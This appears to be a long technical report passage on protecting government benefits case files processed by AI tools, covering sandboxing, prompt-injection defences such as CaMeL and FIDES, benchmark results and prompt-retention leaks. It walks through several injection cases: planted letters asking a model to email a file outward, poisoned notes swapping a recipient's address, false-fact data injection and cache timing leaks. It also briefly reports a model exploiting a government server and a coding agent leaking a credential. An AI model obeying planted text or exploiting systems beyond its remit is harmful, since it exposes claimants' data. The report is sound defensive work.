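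Later documents make that explanation less likely. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that its model had found a way to make the server run instructions without a private account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. Services Australia's security team confirmed that the server had a vulnerability. An open guest entrance and a vulnerable server may both have contributed, because a flaw is easier to reach when no login is required.

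The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), calls for agencies to reduce old technology, limit internet-facing systems where possible and continue moving data into secure, centralised environments. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) had already warned that attackers may use AI to develop ways of exploiting flaws within hours, and that internet-facing services are at particular risk.

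The benefits department's case store should therefore be unreachable from the public internet and should check every request, including those from inside the department. A well-built sandbox around the summariser would not protect claimants if an outsider could reach the same files through an old reporting website.

### A sandbox for the benefits tool

The benefits tool needs so little access that its sandbox can be strict. The department's best choice is to run the tool on its own servers, on a network with no internet route, if it has the staff to maintain them. Otherwise, it can use a government-authorised cloud over a private connection and accept that the supplier will receive the files.

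One case file would pass through the system as follows:

1. The dispatcher takes the next case number from the queue, obtains a key that can read only that file for five minutes, and copies the file into a new microVM. The key stays with the dispatcher.
2. The parser runs inside the microVM under an account without administrator rights. It has no network connection, including name lookups, and no credentials. It has two minutes and a fixed amount of memory to produce plain text.
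3. The dispatcher collects the text, destroys the microVM and sends the text to the model server. The server accepts connections only from the dispatcher and cannot open any of its own.
4. The model server returns a summary and a label. The dispatcher saves them beside the case file as plain text, using a permission that lets it add this one record but not change or delete anything else.
5. A member of staff confirms the label before the case moves in the queue.

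The time limits are starting values, which the department should adjust after measuring how long real files take to process. The allow-list has one entry, the model server, and only the dispatcher can connect to it. Two administrators have to approve any addition to the list. Updates arrive through a separate process while the system is not handling files.

The dispatcher is the most powerful part of this design because it can request a key for any case in the queue. It should never interpret the text it carries, and it should take case numbers only from the queue, so that nothing written in a letter can make it open another file. If any step fails or times out, the dispatcher leaves the case in its normal place and sends the caseworker a notice to read the file without a summary.

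## Separating the model that reads from the part that acts

The dispatcher in the benefits tool's sandbox has wide access but never interprets the text it carries. Security researchers have applied the same idea to whole applications. They assume planted text will fool the model that reads it, and design the surrounding software so that a fooled model can do little harm.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such arrangements. In all six, once a model has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern limits what the agent can do.

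### Patterns that suit case files

The most restrictive pattern lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the result. An official might type "show me the latest medical report", and the model would turn that into one of ten permitted searches. The report would go straight to the official's screen without passing through the model, so an instruction planted in the report would have no effect. This works for finding records but not for summarising them, because a summariser has to read the text. The benefits tool's four urgency labels are also a fixed list, but the model reads the file before choosing, so a letter in the file can still push it towards the wrong label.

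In another pattern, the model commits to a list of steps before it reads any records. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant told to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Before opening the calendar, the assistant commits to reading today's entries and then emailing the boss at a known address. A planted calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

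A hostile document can also do less damage if each document gets its own model call. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and send them to the accounts team. The model checks each file in an isolated call that returns only whether the file is an invoice, and ordinary code collects the files marked as invoices. A malicious file can't affect how the model reads the others. It could still be wrongly marked as an invoice, but its author could get the same result by sending a fake invoice.

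The benefits tool already uses one call per case file, but each file holds documents from several people. The department could split the work further, with one call for the former partner's letter, another for the medical report and so on. Each call would fill in a short form giving the document's date, any deadline it mentions and whether it reports an eviction. Ordinary code would then merge the forms. The former partner could still lie in the letter, but the letter couldn't make the model drop the diagnosis from the medical report or copy out an address that appears only in the claim form.

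The forms must be limited to dates, numbers and fixed choices. If they contain free text and another model summarizes them on one page, a planted instruction can reach that model through the text. Splitting the file also lowers quality, because no single call receives both the landlord's letter and the bank statements, so none can detect that they contradict each other.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also suggest removing the user's words from the prompt before the model writes its reply. That protects against a hostile user, so it matters more for a public chatbot than for the benefits tool, which outsiders can't type into.

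### The two-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary code passes messages between them. When the quarantined model extracts an email address from a letter, the code stores it under a name such as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model can then specify VAR1 as the recipient of a message, and the code fills in the real address when it makes the call.

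Planted text therefore never reaches the model that has the tools, but the quarantined model still supplies the values those tools use. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this weakness in 2025, and Willison accepted the criticism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In the DeepMind example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes gets the quarantined model to return a different address. The software then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

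### How CaMeL tracks each value

Debenedetti and colleagues built a system called CaMeL to close this gap. It keeps the two models and adds a record of where every value came from. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, and Willison's account, it works as follows:

1. The user types a request, which CaMeL treats as trusted. The privileged model turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python, before the system has opened any record.
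2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program one step at a time. When a step needs something from a record, the interpreter sends the text to the quarantined model and specifies the kind of answer it wants, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter stores the answer with labels for its sources and its permitted readers. A value worked out from other values inherits their labels.
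4. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small function that looks at the tool, the values going into it and their labels. The policy allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

In Bob's case, the address comes from notes that an attacker could have edited. A policy that accepts only trusted recipients would block the email or require the user's approval.

The interpreter can track values only while they stay inside the program. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that the labels disappear once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. A developer would lose the protection by pasting the quarantined model's answer into the privileged model's prompt to help it plan.

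CaMeL also helps protect confidential records, because the privileged model receives the request but not the files. A department could use a powerful commercial model to plan and a smaller one on its own servers to read the files. Staff would have to refer to cases by number, since a claimant's name in the request would still go to the supplier.

CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so it is hard to write a rule about the whole job. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the program before it runs. With this check, a department could require an official's approval before any change to the queue, on every path the program could take. If the checker finds a path without that approval, it returns the path as a counterexample and the privileged model tries to repair the program. The checker handles loops conservatively, so it sometimes rejects safe programs.

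### FIDES and the order of labels

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, in which ordinary code blocks any movement of data that the labels forbid. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed the approach at Microsoft in an agent called FIDES, which chooses its steps as it goes instead of writing a program first. The basic rule is short:

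**Data labelled L may flow to destination D only if L ≤ D.**

Here ≤ means "no more restricted than", and each label has two parts. The integrity part is T (trusted) or U (untrusted), with T ≤ U. Trusted data may go anywhere that accepts untrusted data, but untrusted data may not go where the policy requires trusted data.

The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data, S. If R is the set of people who can see the destination, then S ≤ R only when everyone in R is also in S. An email to three people passes this check if all three may read its contents.

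When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both, written L₁ ⊔ L₂. Anything combined with untrusted data becomes untrusted, and only people who could read both pieces may read the result. Suppose the caseworker and a medical adviser may read the doctor's report, and the caseworker and the housing team may read the landlord's letter. Only the caseworker may then read a summary that draws on both. Computer scientists call a set of labels ordered and combined in this way a lattice. The idea goes back to the 1970s, and *Flowsh* (2026) uses the same kind of lattice to control agents that type commands into a computer.

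FIDES hides data from its planning model when the data would change the label of the model's conversation. If a tool returns an untrusted email, FIDES stores the body in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can have a quarantined model answer a question about the email. It can also open the variable, but doing so makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the policy then blocks consequential actions.

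Strict labels would stop an agent from doing anything that depends on the content of an email, such as adding a meeting to a calendar if the email asks for one. Costa and colleagues therefore let a policy make an exception for very small answers. A yes or no carries one bit of information, and a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, too little to hold a planted instruction or someone's address. Small answers can still do harm, though. The benefits tool's four labels carry at most two bits, but that is enough for a claimant to jump the queue.

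### When a letter asks for the file

Suppose the department gives the benefits tool an email function so that it can send each summary to the caseworker. A letter in one claimant's file contains a hidden instruction to email the whole file to an outside address. If a single model both reads the file and controls the email function, it may comply. In a split design, the program could look like this:

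```
file       = open_case(case_number)
summary    = reading_model("Summarise on one page", file)
label      = reading_model("Choose one of four labels", file)
caseworker = staff_directory(case_number)
send_email(to = caseworker, text = summary)
propose_label(case_number, label)
```

The reading model has no tools, so it can't send anything. It might repeat the planted instruction in the summary, but the program has no step that emails the file elsewhere, and the recipient comes from a staff directory that claimants can't edit.

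The department also doesn't need a privileged model here. The steps are the same for all 50,000 files, so a developer can write the program once and a colleague can review it. A planning model is useful only when officials make varied requests.

The labels matter if the department later adds a step that emails the summary to the claimant's doctor. If the program takes the doctor's address from the file, the letter can supply a false one, as the meeting notes did with Bob's address. The label check catches this because the address is untrusted and the policy requires a trusted recipient. The department can fix the problem by taking the address from an official register of doctors.

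The urgency label fails both parts of the check. It comes from an untrusted file, so it can't move the case until an official has confirmed it, as Meta's rule also required. It also carries the medical report's access restrictions, so only people allowed to read the report can see the label. If the allocation team isn't allowed to read medical reports, strict enforcement would keep the label from the people who need it to allocate work. The department would have to make a deliberate exception for them.

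The letter can still make the summary wrong. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email instructs the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and the agent sends it as planned. A policy could require both the recipient and the content of a message to be trusted, but that would block every summary the benefits tool writes, because every file contains outsiders' text. Only checks on the output can catch a false summary sent to the right person.

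A program that branches gives outsiders some further influence. If it alerts a manager whenever the file reports an eviction, anyone who can get a letter into the file can trigger the alert. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that these designs guarantee the planned course of action only if the quarantined model cannot control which steps run. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found an extreme case when testing CaMeL with its policies turned off. A user told the agent to follow the instructions in a file, so the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the file's text determined which branch ran. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, permits a milder form of this influence, which it calls "branch steering". Reviewers should therefore examine every branch as if an outsider could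 choose it.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. It pairs ordinary user tasks with attacks planted in the data the agent reads. *SPA* (2026) defines the two usual measures. Task completion is the share of runs that pass the benchmark's check that the user's task was done. Attack success is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal.

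Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its label checks switched off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. Adding the same checks to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, but its task completion rate was then lower than that of FIDES, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, a model better at reasoning. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably handle the variables better.

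Many of the tasks that FIDES failed were ones it was supposed to refuse. Several banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Costa and colleagues classed 44% of banking tasks as dependent on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of office tasks.

The most favourable figures for CaMeL come from its own developers. According to those figures, as cited in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks alone and found a much larger drop in task completion. They also tested their own agent, Randori, which tracks labels but can make exceptions.

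| Design | Test | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Costa and colleagues, May 2025; GPT-4o, all four areas | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | Same | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES with label checks | Same | 50% | 0 |
| CaMeL | Developers' figures, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, June 2026; o3 | 77% under attack | 0 of the kind it is meant to stop |
| Planning first, no label checks | *SPA*, August 2026 | 53% | 0.4% of attacked runs |
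| CaMeL, policies off | Garby and colleagues, July 2026 revision; GPT-5.2, banking only | 67% | 1 of 240 runs |
| CaMeL, policies on | Same | 38% | 0 of 231 runs |
| Randori | Same | 75% | 2 of 432 runs |

Task completion figures are for runs without an attack, except the developers' figure for CaMeL. The percentages for Costa and colleagues' tests are simple averages across the four areas. Comparisons between papers are rough because the models, tasks and attacks differ. The banking test is also small, with 16 tasks each run three times. The 95% confidence interval for CaMeL with policies on is 38% plus or minus about 27 points.

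The labels only partly explain these low attack rates. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a step that the agent's program would never contain. Planning first generally defeats such attacks without labels. The *SPA* result supports this, since its agent had no flow control and still let through only 0.4% of attacks.

AgentDojo may also understate how much isolation would limit an agent's usefulness in an office. Wang and colleagues argue that the user's prompt fully specifies most tasks in existing benchmarks, which favours designs that ignore everything else the agent reads. When an official asks an agent to "deal with this letter", the right action depends on what the letter says. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that attacks succeed much more often against requests of this kind than against those that name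 the action. Departments can reduce the risk by having staff pick from specific tasks instead of typing an open request.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

AgentDojo's standard attacks were set before most of these defences existed, but a real attacker could study a defence and revise the attack until it worked. Narisetty and colleagues note that researchers did this to twelve defences that rely on the model or on filters around it, and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. They wanted to know whether defences that control actions from outside the model would fail in the same way.

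They tested Progent, which uses ordinary code to check each tool call against a list of permitted calls. A model writes and updates that list, which is Progent's weak point, so they aimed their adaptive attack at that model. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, and they repeated the whole test three times. The standard attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the adaptive attack succeeded in 2.6%.

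This is encouraging but weak evidence. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because disguising the planted instruction also made the agent less likely to follow it. A better attack might have succeeded. In the office tasks, no attack worked even without the defence, so the result depends only on the banking and Slack tasks. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a security company building products on this type of defence. They say their result is consistent with such defences being harder to beat but does not prove it, and they leave CaMeL for future work.

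*AutoDojo* adds some independent support. Ma and colleagues used a model to rewrite attacks, with no feedback except whether each attempt had succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, five defences had kept the success rate of standard attacks close to zero. The rewritten attacks got past all of these defences except Progent.

An attacker can also plant false facts instead of instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) disguised untrusted text as trusted details, such as a sender's name. Their attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that stopped almost all planted instructions.

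### What a proof can guarantee

Testing can't cover every attack, so Garby and colleagues tried to prove that labels work. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and every operation passes labels on. They wrote their proofs in Lean, which checks each step by computer. The proofs cover the interpreter that runs the agent as well as the idealised design.

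The main theorem concerns noninterference. Take two runs that differ only in data an outsider may not see. Apart from whether the program finishes, the outsider should learn nothing from the results that would tell the runs apart. Models choose their words partly at random, so the theorem compares probabilities rather than single answers. If the two runs fail to finish with probabilities d₁ and d₂, then

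Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2,

where Δ is half the sum of the differences in probability across all the results that the outsider could see. If the runs fail to finish 2% and 4% of the time, Δ is at most 0.03. If they always finish, it is zero.

Garby and colleagues also identified leaks in CaMeL that such a proof rules out. One occurs when a secret determines whether the program changes a variable. If the program skips the change, CaMeL leaves the variable labelled public, even though its unchanged value now reveals something about the secret. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that the multi-agent version has the same flaw. Another leak occurs because CaMeL retries after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit, and because the retries happen outside the part of the system that tracks labels, an attacker could collect a whole secret one bit at a time. Randori keeps its retries inside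 the tracked system and does trial runs on artificial data before handling real data.

FIDES is designed to give a narrower guarantee. It stops secret data from being copied directly to a forbidden destination, but an observer may still infer something about the data from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because a stricter guarantee would block almost all outside communication after the agent has read a secret. They also don't account for clues such as how long a step takes.

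Even a complete proof assumes that developers have labelled the sources correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool, and it does not show that a document is true. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file with a request for a different payment. Randori had permission to treat the file as trusted for that purpose and made the attacker's payment.

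Garby and colleagues call such permission an endorsement. Another theorem shows that endorsing data as trusted can't expose it to anyone who wasn't already allowed to read it. In the benefits tool, an official who confirms an urgency label would make it trusted enough to move the case, but the confirmation would not allow the allocation team to see the label.

### What the designs cost

The main drawback is that the system can no longer do some of its work. Under the standard attack, Narisetty and colleagues' agent completed 45% of its tasks without Progent and 27% with it. A benefits department would lose little by using a fixed program for its summaries, because the steps never vary. An agent that handles correspondence would lose much more, because what it needs to do depends on the letters.

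These systems also need more computing. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures showing CaMeL processes 2.8 times as much input text as an undefended agent and produces 2.7 times as much output. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task in their test. In Wang and colleagues' tests, agents with defences that control their actions cost up to three times as much to run as agents with no defence.

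Someone also has to assign the labels and keep them up to date. A marking such as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE doesn't list who may read a document, so the department would have to start from the access list in its case system. Integrity labels are easier to assign but don't distinguish much, because almost everything in a benefits file comes from outsiders. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. The benefits department should instead treat any unlabelled document as untrusted and readable only by the caseworker.

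Staff can defeat the labels by accident. CaMeL treats whatever the user types as trusted, so if an official pastes a paragraph from a claimant's letter into a request, that paragraph has the same authority as the official's own words. Frequent requests for approval also bring back the risk that people approve them without checking.

Exceptions make a strict system usable, but each one allows a data flow that the labels would otherwise block. When Garby and colleagues removed Randori's ability to endorse data, task completion fell from 75% to 63% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another. They object to FIDES's exception for small answers because a reviewer of a particular run can't tell an intended exception from a real leak. In LLMbda, each endorsement is an explicit instruction in the program, so a reviewer can find it.

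The benefits tool would need two exceptions, one to let a confirmed label move a case and one to let the allocation team see the label. Sending the summary to the claimant's doctor would require a much larger exception, because a page of free text can include the claimant's new address.

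## Stateless processing: limiting what is kept

The sandbox and the label checks control where a case file can go while the benefits tool processes it. A copy left in a log, a cache or a backup can still leak months later, through a break-in or a mistake that has nothing to do with the file's contents. Stateless processing aims to leave no such copy.

Training sets the numbers that make up a model, and reading a case file does not change them. Any copies of the file that persist are therefore in the software around the model, where engineers can look for them and usually turn off the function that saves them.

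### A strict definition

Apple's 2024 announcement of *Private Cloud Compute*, its servers for AI requests too demanding for a phone, contains an unusually strict version of the requirement. The servers may use personal data only to answer the request. Nobody except the user may see the data, even while the server is processing it, and this rule includes Apple's staff. None of the data may be kept once the user has the answer, including in logs or for debugging.

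As part of the ban on staff access, Apple says it left out remote shells and interactive debugging tools (quoted in Gruber, 2024). Engineers normally use these to log in to a running server and inspect it. Without them, faults are harder to diagnose, but an intruder or a curious employee has one less way to read requests.

Apple added four requirements, which mostly concern whether anyone can rely on the first. Technical measures must enforce the guarantees. No staff member may have special access that overrides these guarantees. An attacker must not be able to steer a chosen person's requests to a particular server. Outside researchers must be able to inspect the software and check that the servers are running it.

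In the benefits tool, the "user" is the department, and the answer is the summary and label that the dispatcher saves in the case system, where they stay as part of the claimant's record. The parser, the model server and any supplier should keep nothing.

Soon after Apple's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits wrote in *PCC* (2024) that a system can leave no trace if it only answers requests, but not if it also trains on them, because training retains something of the data. A supplier that trains on case files is therefore not running a stateless service, no matter how quickly it deletes the originals.

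Apple has since extended the design beyond its own data centres. Its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a version on Google Cloud that keeps all five requirements and uses security features in Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Ernst & Young's *Independent Service Auditor's Assurance Report* (2026) covers Apple's controls over the Private Cloud Compute provisioning system from May 2025 to April 2026. Such an audit assesses controls over a period, so it cannot confirm what happened to any one request.

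Most suppliers offer something weaker called zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and answers after serving a request. The promise does not cover who can see a request during processing, and it may have exceptions for legal demands or suspected abuse. The customer usually cannot check whether the supplier keeps it.

### Where content can persist

Text from a case file can remain in at least nine places. The retention periods below are typical, but suppliers change their defaults and a government edition may differ from the commercial one, so the department needs written figures for the exact service it buys.

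| Place | Who controls it | How long content usually lasts | How to prevent or limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The department's application, or a supplier that stores chats | Until someone deletes it or it expires | Start every file with an empty history; turn off storage at the supplier |
| Agent memory | Whoever runs the agent | Indefinitely | Leave the feature off; give the agent no folder it can write to |
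| Search index | Usually the department | As long as the document, or longer if deletion misses the index | Do not index files for a one-off summary; delete index entries with the document |
| Prompt cache | Whoever runs the model server | Minutes to hours, sometimes a day | Turn it off, or cache only the system prompt |
| Abuse-monitoring logs | The supplier | Often up to 30 days, longer for suspicious requests | Negotiate an exemption or zero data retention |
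| Application logs | The department and the supplier | Weeks to years | Record case numbers and times, not text |
| Crash reports | Whoever runs the software, and sometimes its maker | Until someone deletes them | Disable copies of memory and automatic uploads |
| Backups | The department and the supplier | Weeks or months after deletion of the original | Exclude temporary storage |
| Training data | The supplier | As long as the dataset or any model trained on it | Forbid training in the contract |

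A search index needs the same protection as the files it was built from. It often stores lists of numbers instead of text, but those numbers capture the meaning of each passage and can reveal much of what it said.

The training entry matters most when staff use consumer products. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some of the chats held sensitive personal information. Business and government contracts commonly exclude this use.

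Several incidents in 2026 involved copies that an ordinary inventory could easily have missed. In *Security event* (2026), the hosting company Together AI told customers that some prompts they had sent it in June and July had leaked. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the company had collected samples of real requests for software testing and put them in a private online repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository by mistake, and an outsider downloaded the samples. Most of the requests came from four days. A department that had asked only about abuse monitoring and training would not have learned of this copy.

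The *Security Incident Report* (2026) from NEAR AI, another hosting company, describes an intruder who obtained chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents on a system the company had already replaced. Two customers' access keys were also exposed because they appeared in logs.

The supplier's own suppliers can also hold copies. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that a break-in at the hosting company Fireworks AI exposed some conversations with the assistant in Notion, a note-taking product. A department buying such a product would need the inventory from both the product's maker and its hosting company.

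### Leaks from a shared cache

The prompt cache can leak information even if no one opens it. Before a model writes its first word, the server runs a large calculation over the whole prompt. If the next prompt begins with the same text, the server can reuse the stored result for that part, which saves time and money. The benefits tool sends the same system prompt 50,000 times a year, so it would gain a little from caching.

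A request that matches something in the cache also gets a faster answer, so a person who shares the cache can learn from the response time whether someone else recently sent a particular text. Gu and colleagues at Stanford University reported in 2025 that seven commercial services were sharing caches between customers. Several of the services changed their systems after the researchers contacted them.

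This leak is narrow because it lets an attacker confirm a guess but not retrieve a file. It is most worrying for short, predictable text, such as a standard form with only a name or a diagnosis filled in. Keeping each customer's cache separate stops other customers from measuring it. In the benefits tool, the server should cache only the system prompt, which contains nothing about any claimant. A zero-retention contract may still allow a cache that lasts minutes, so the department should ask about caching separately.

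### How stored memory carries an attack forward

Memory can also let one hostile document affect later cases. Suppose the department let its tool keep notes of useful facts about landlords and doctors. A landlord's letter might lead the model to note that this landlord's account of arrears is always reliable. Months later, the model would read that note while summarising another tenant's file, and nothing in that file would explain the bias.

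AI agents can keep a form of memory that many users never notice. When a long session approaches the limit on how much text a model can read at once, the agent's software has a model summarise the earlier conversation and continues from the summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,108 automatic summaries recorded in Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents. The software added every one to the conversation as though the user had written it.

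Progent bases its list of permitted tool calls on the user's request. A summary undermines this because it puts material from documents in the user's position, and an attacker may have written some of that material.

In one test, the user had named the account that should receive the rent. An attacker's notice gave a different account but contained no instruction to the model. The user later asked the agent to pay the rent. When Progent generated its list from the summary, the list allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one list generator and 59% with another. When Progent used the user's own words instead, the list never allowed that payment.

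The results depend on a change Fei and colleagues made to Progent so that it writes a new list for each request. The summary would not affect a list fixed at the start of the session, but with a fixed list the agent completed only 12% of later tasks, compared with 68% when Progent updated the list.

A better summary would not fully solve the problem. Models that wrote the summaries often marked planted instructions as suspicious, because genuine records rarely address an AI system. They seldom marked a false account number, which looks just like a real one. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that sees only the text and has no separate information about who wrote it:

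p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

Here p_L is the probability that the system permits an action based on a legitimate record, and p_A is the probability that it permits one based on an attacker's forgery. P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of what the system reads in each case. TV, the total variation distance, measures how distinguishable these distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If the distance is 0.1, a system that accepts 90% of legitimate records must accept at least 80% of forgeries. If forgeries look exactly like legitimate records, the system must accept both equally often.

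Their remedy therefore adds a record of what the user wrote. Software attaches a cryptographic tag to each thing the user types and keeps those words unchanged through every summary. The model can read the summary, but the component that grants permissions receives only the tagged words. In 40 attacked runs, no attacker's action succeeded, and the design also withstood eight attacks the researchers tailored to it. The design cannot tell whether an account number in a document is genuine if the user never gave one, and it treats anything the user pastes as the user's own words.

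The benefits tool avoids all this more simply by starting a new session for each file. As a result, the model cannot detect when the same suspicious letter appears in twenty claims. An ordinary program that compares documents could check for that without giving the model a memory.

### What a thief can still take

Stateless processing also reduces what a later breach exposes. Suppose a supplier keeps the benefits tool's prompts for 30 days to look for abuse. At 50,000 files a year, a thief who copies that log gets about 4,100 case files. If the supplier keeps nothing, a thief who breaks in gets only the files being processed at the time.

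The advantage disappears if the thief keeps access to the system. Someone who copies each request as it arrives would collect about 12,500 files in three months, whatever the retention setting, because every request has to exist in readable form while the model works on it.

This happened at several AI hosting companies in 2026, according to research by the industrial security company Dragos. Its chief research officer, HD Moore, published the results on 19 November (Moore, *Three breaches, endless leaks*, 2026). The research is the most direct evidence so far on whether zero-retention promises protect customers.

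### The Dragos study

Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt carried its own canaries, false secrets that reveal a leak when someone uses them. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) reports that these included web links and working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Dragos recorded every use of a key. Because each canary appeared in only one prompt, the researchers could trace its use to the model, route and privacy setting involved.

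The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that researchers found attackers stealing prompts from three hosting providers. The earliest theft began in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the thief took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained about two hundred keys. The thief tried some of them within hours, searched the accounts for more secrets and attempted to create new users.

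Some of those keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model read them. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic as it entered the provider's system. If so, the theft probably occurred before the software applied any retention setting. Dragos has not confirmed this as the cause, but it fits what happened at the other two providers, where some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention. Moore said that a privacy flag does not help when the attacker is already inside the system.

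Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, adds that real customers' requests passed through the same systems as the bait. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those requests too.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace, independent sellers offer access to models, and each request goes to the cheapest seller. Dragos found sellers who had switched on request logging and were reading the requests. These sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on the researchers' test servers.

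Customers could not always tell that their prompts were going to such sellers. One of the keys leaked this way had passed through a different routing service, which was forwarding some traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The service later told Dragos that it had stopped. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes to AI models, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

Dragos also examined a Chinese AI lab, which it does not name. The lab's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. They also opened links in prompts sent to American companies that resell the lab's models.

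In one case, someone posted a secret link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy of the text.

### How the companies responded

OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many hosting companies through a single service. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published on 22 November, OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and notified potentially affected customers. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. Some of these belonged to providers that the researchers had identified, and others lost the status as a precaution. An endpoint must now pass checks to regain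 the status, and OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to keep testing. It reported no breach of its own systems.

Ordinary security work can break a promise not to retain data. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, summarises a notice from the Chinese company MiniMax. Its security monitoring had been extracting web addresses from some forwarded requests, including zero-retention ones. It saved the addresses in logs and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax turned this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the addresses from its logs. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

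A web address in a case file may itself be confidential, for example if it opens a private medical document. The retention promise therefore has to cover security logs as well as the main store of prompts.

### How far the findings reach

Dragos, which sells security products, has not named the three hacked providers. OpenRouter has not named the three it removed, and neither company has said whether they are the same three. Together's leak included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers, so it may be one of Dragos's cases, but Dragos has not confirmed this. These gaps make the study hard for outsiders to check. But OpenRouter acted on the findings, and some providers have published their own incident notices.

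A canary also reveals a theft only if someone uses it. A thief who copied prompts but didn't use the keys would go undetected, so the true number of breaches could be higher. Visiting a link is weaker evidence than using a key, because an automatic scanner can open a link without anyone reading the prompt, as in MiniMax's account.

The published accounts describe tests of widely used commercial services and give no results for a government-authorised cloud. Such a cloud may be better protected, because assessors have examined it and requests to it usually pass through fewer companies. Dragos's results cannot show how much better protected it is, but they do show that the retention setting alone is weak evidence of safety on any service where the customer cannot see what happens to a request.

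For the benefits department, the simplest precaution is to deal directly with the company that runs the model and require it to list every other company that handles requests. Hong Kong's government goes further in its July 2026 guide, which tells staff not to enter classified or personal data into external or public AI platforms, according to the anoni.net digest. Taiwan's rules bar officials from giving confidential information to generative AI, with an exception for closed models on the government's own premises. Officials may use these, depending on the information's classification, once the government has confirmed that the environment is secure.

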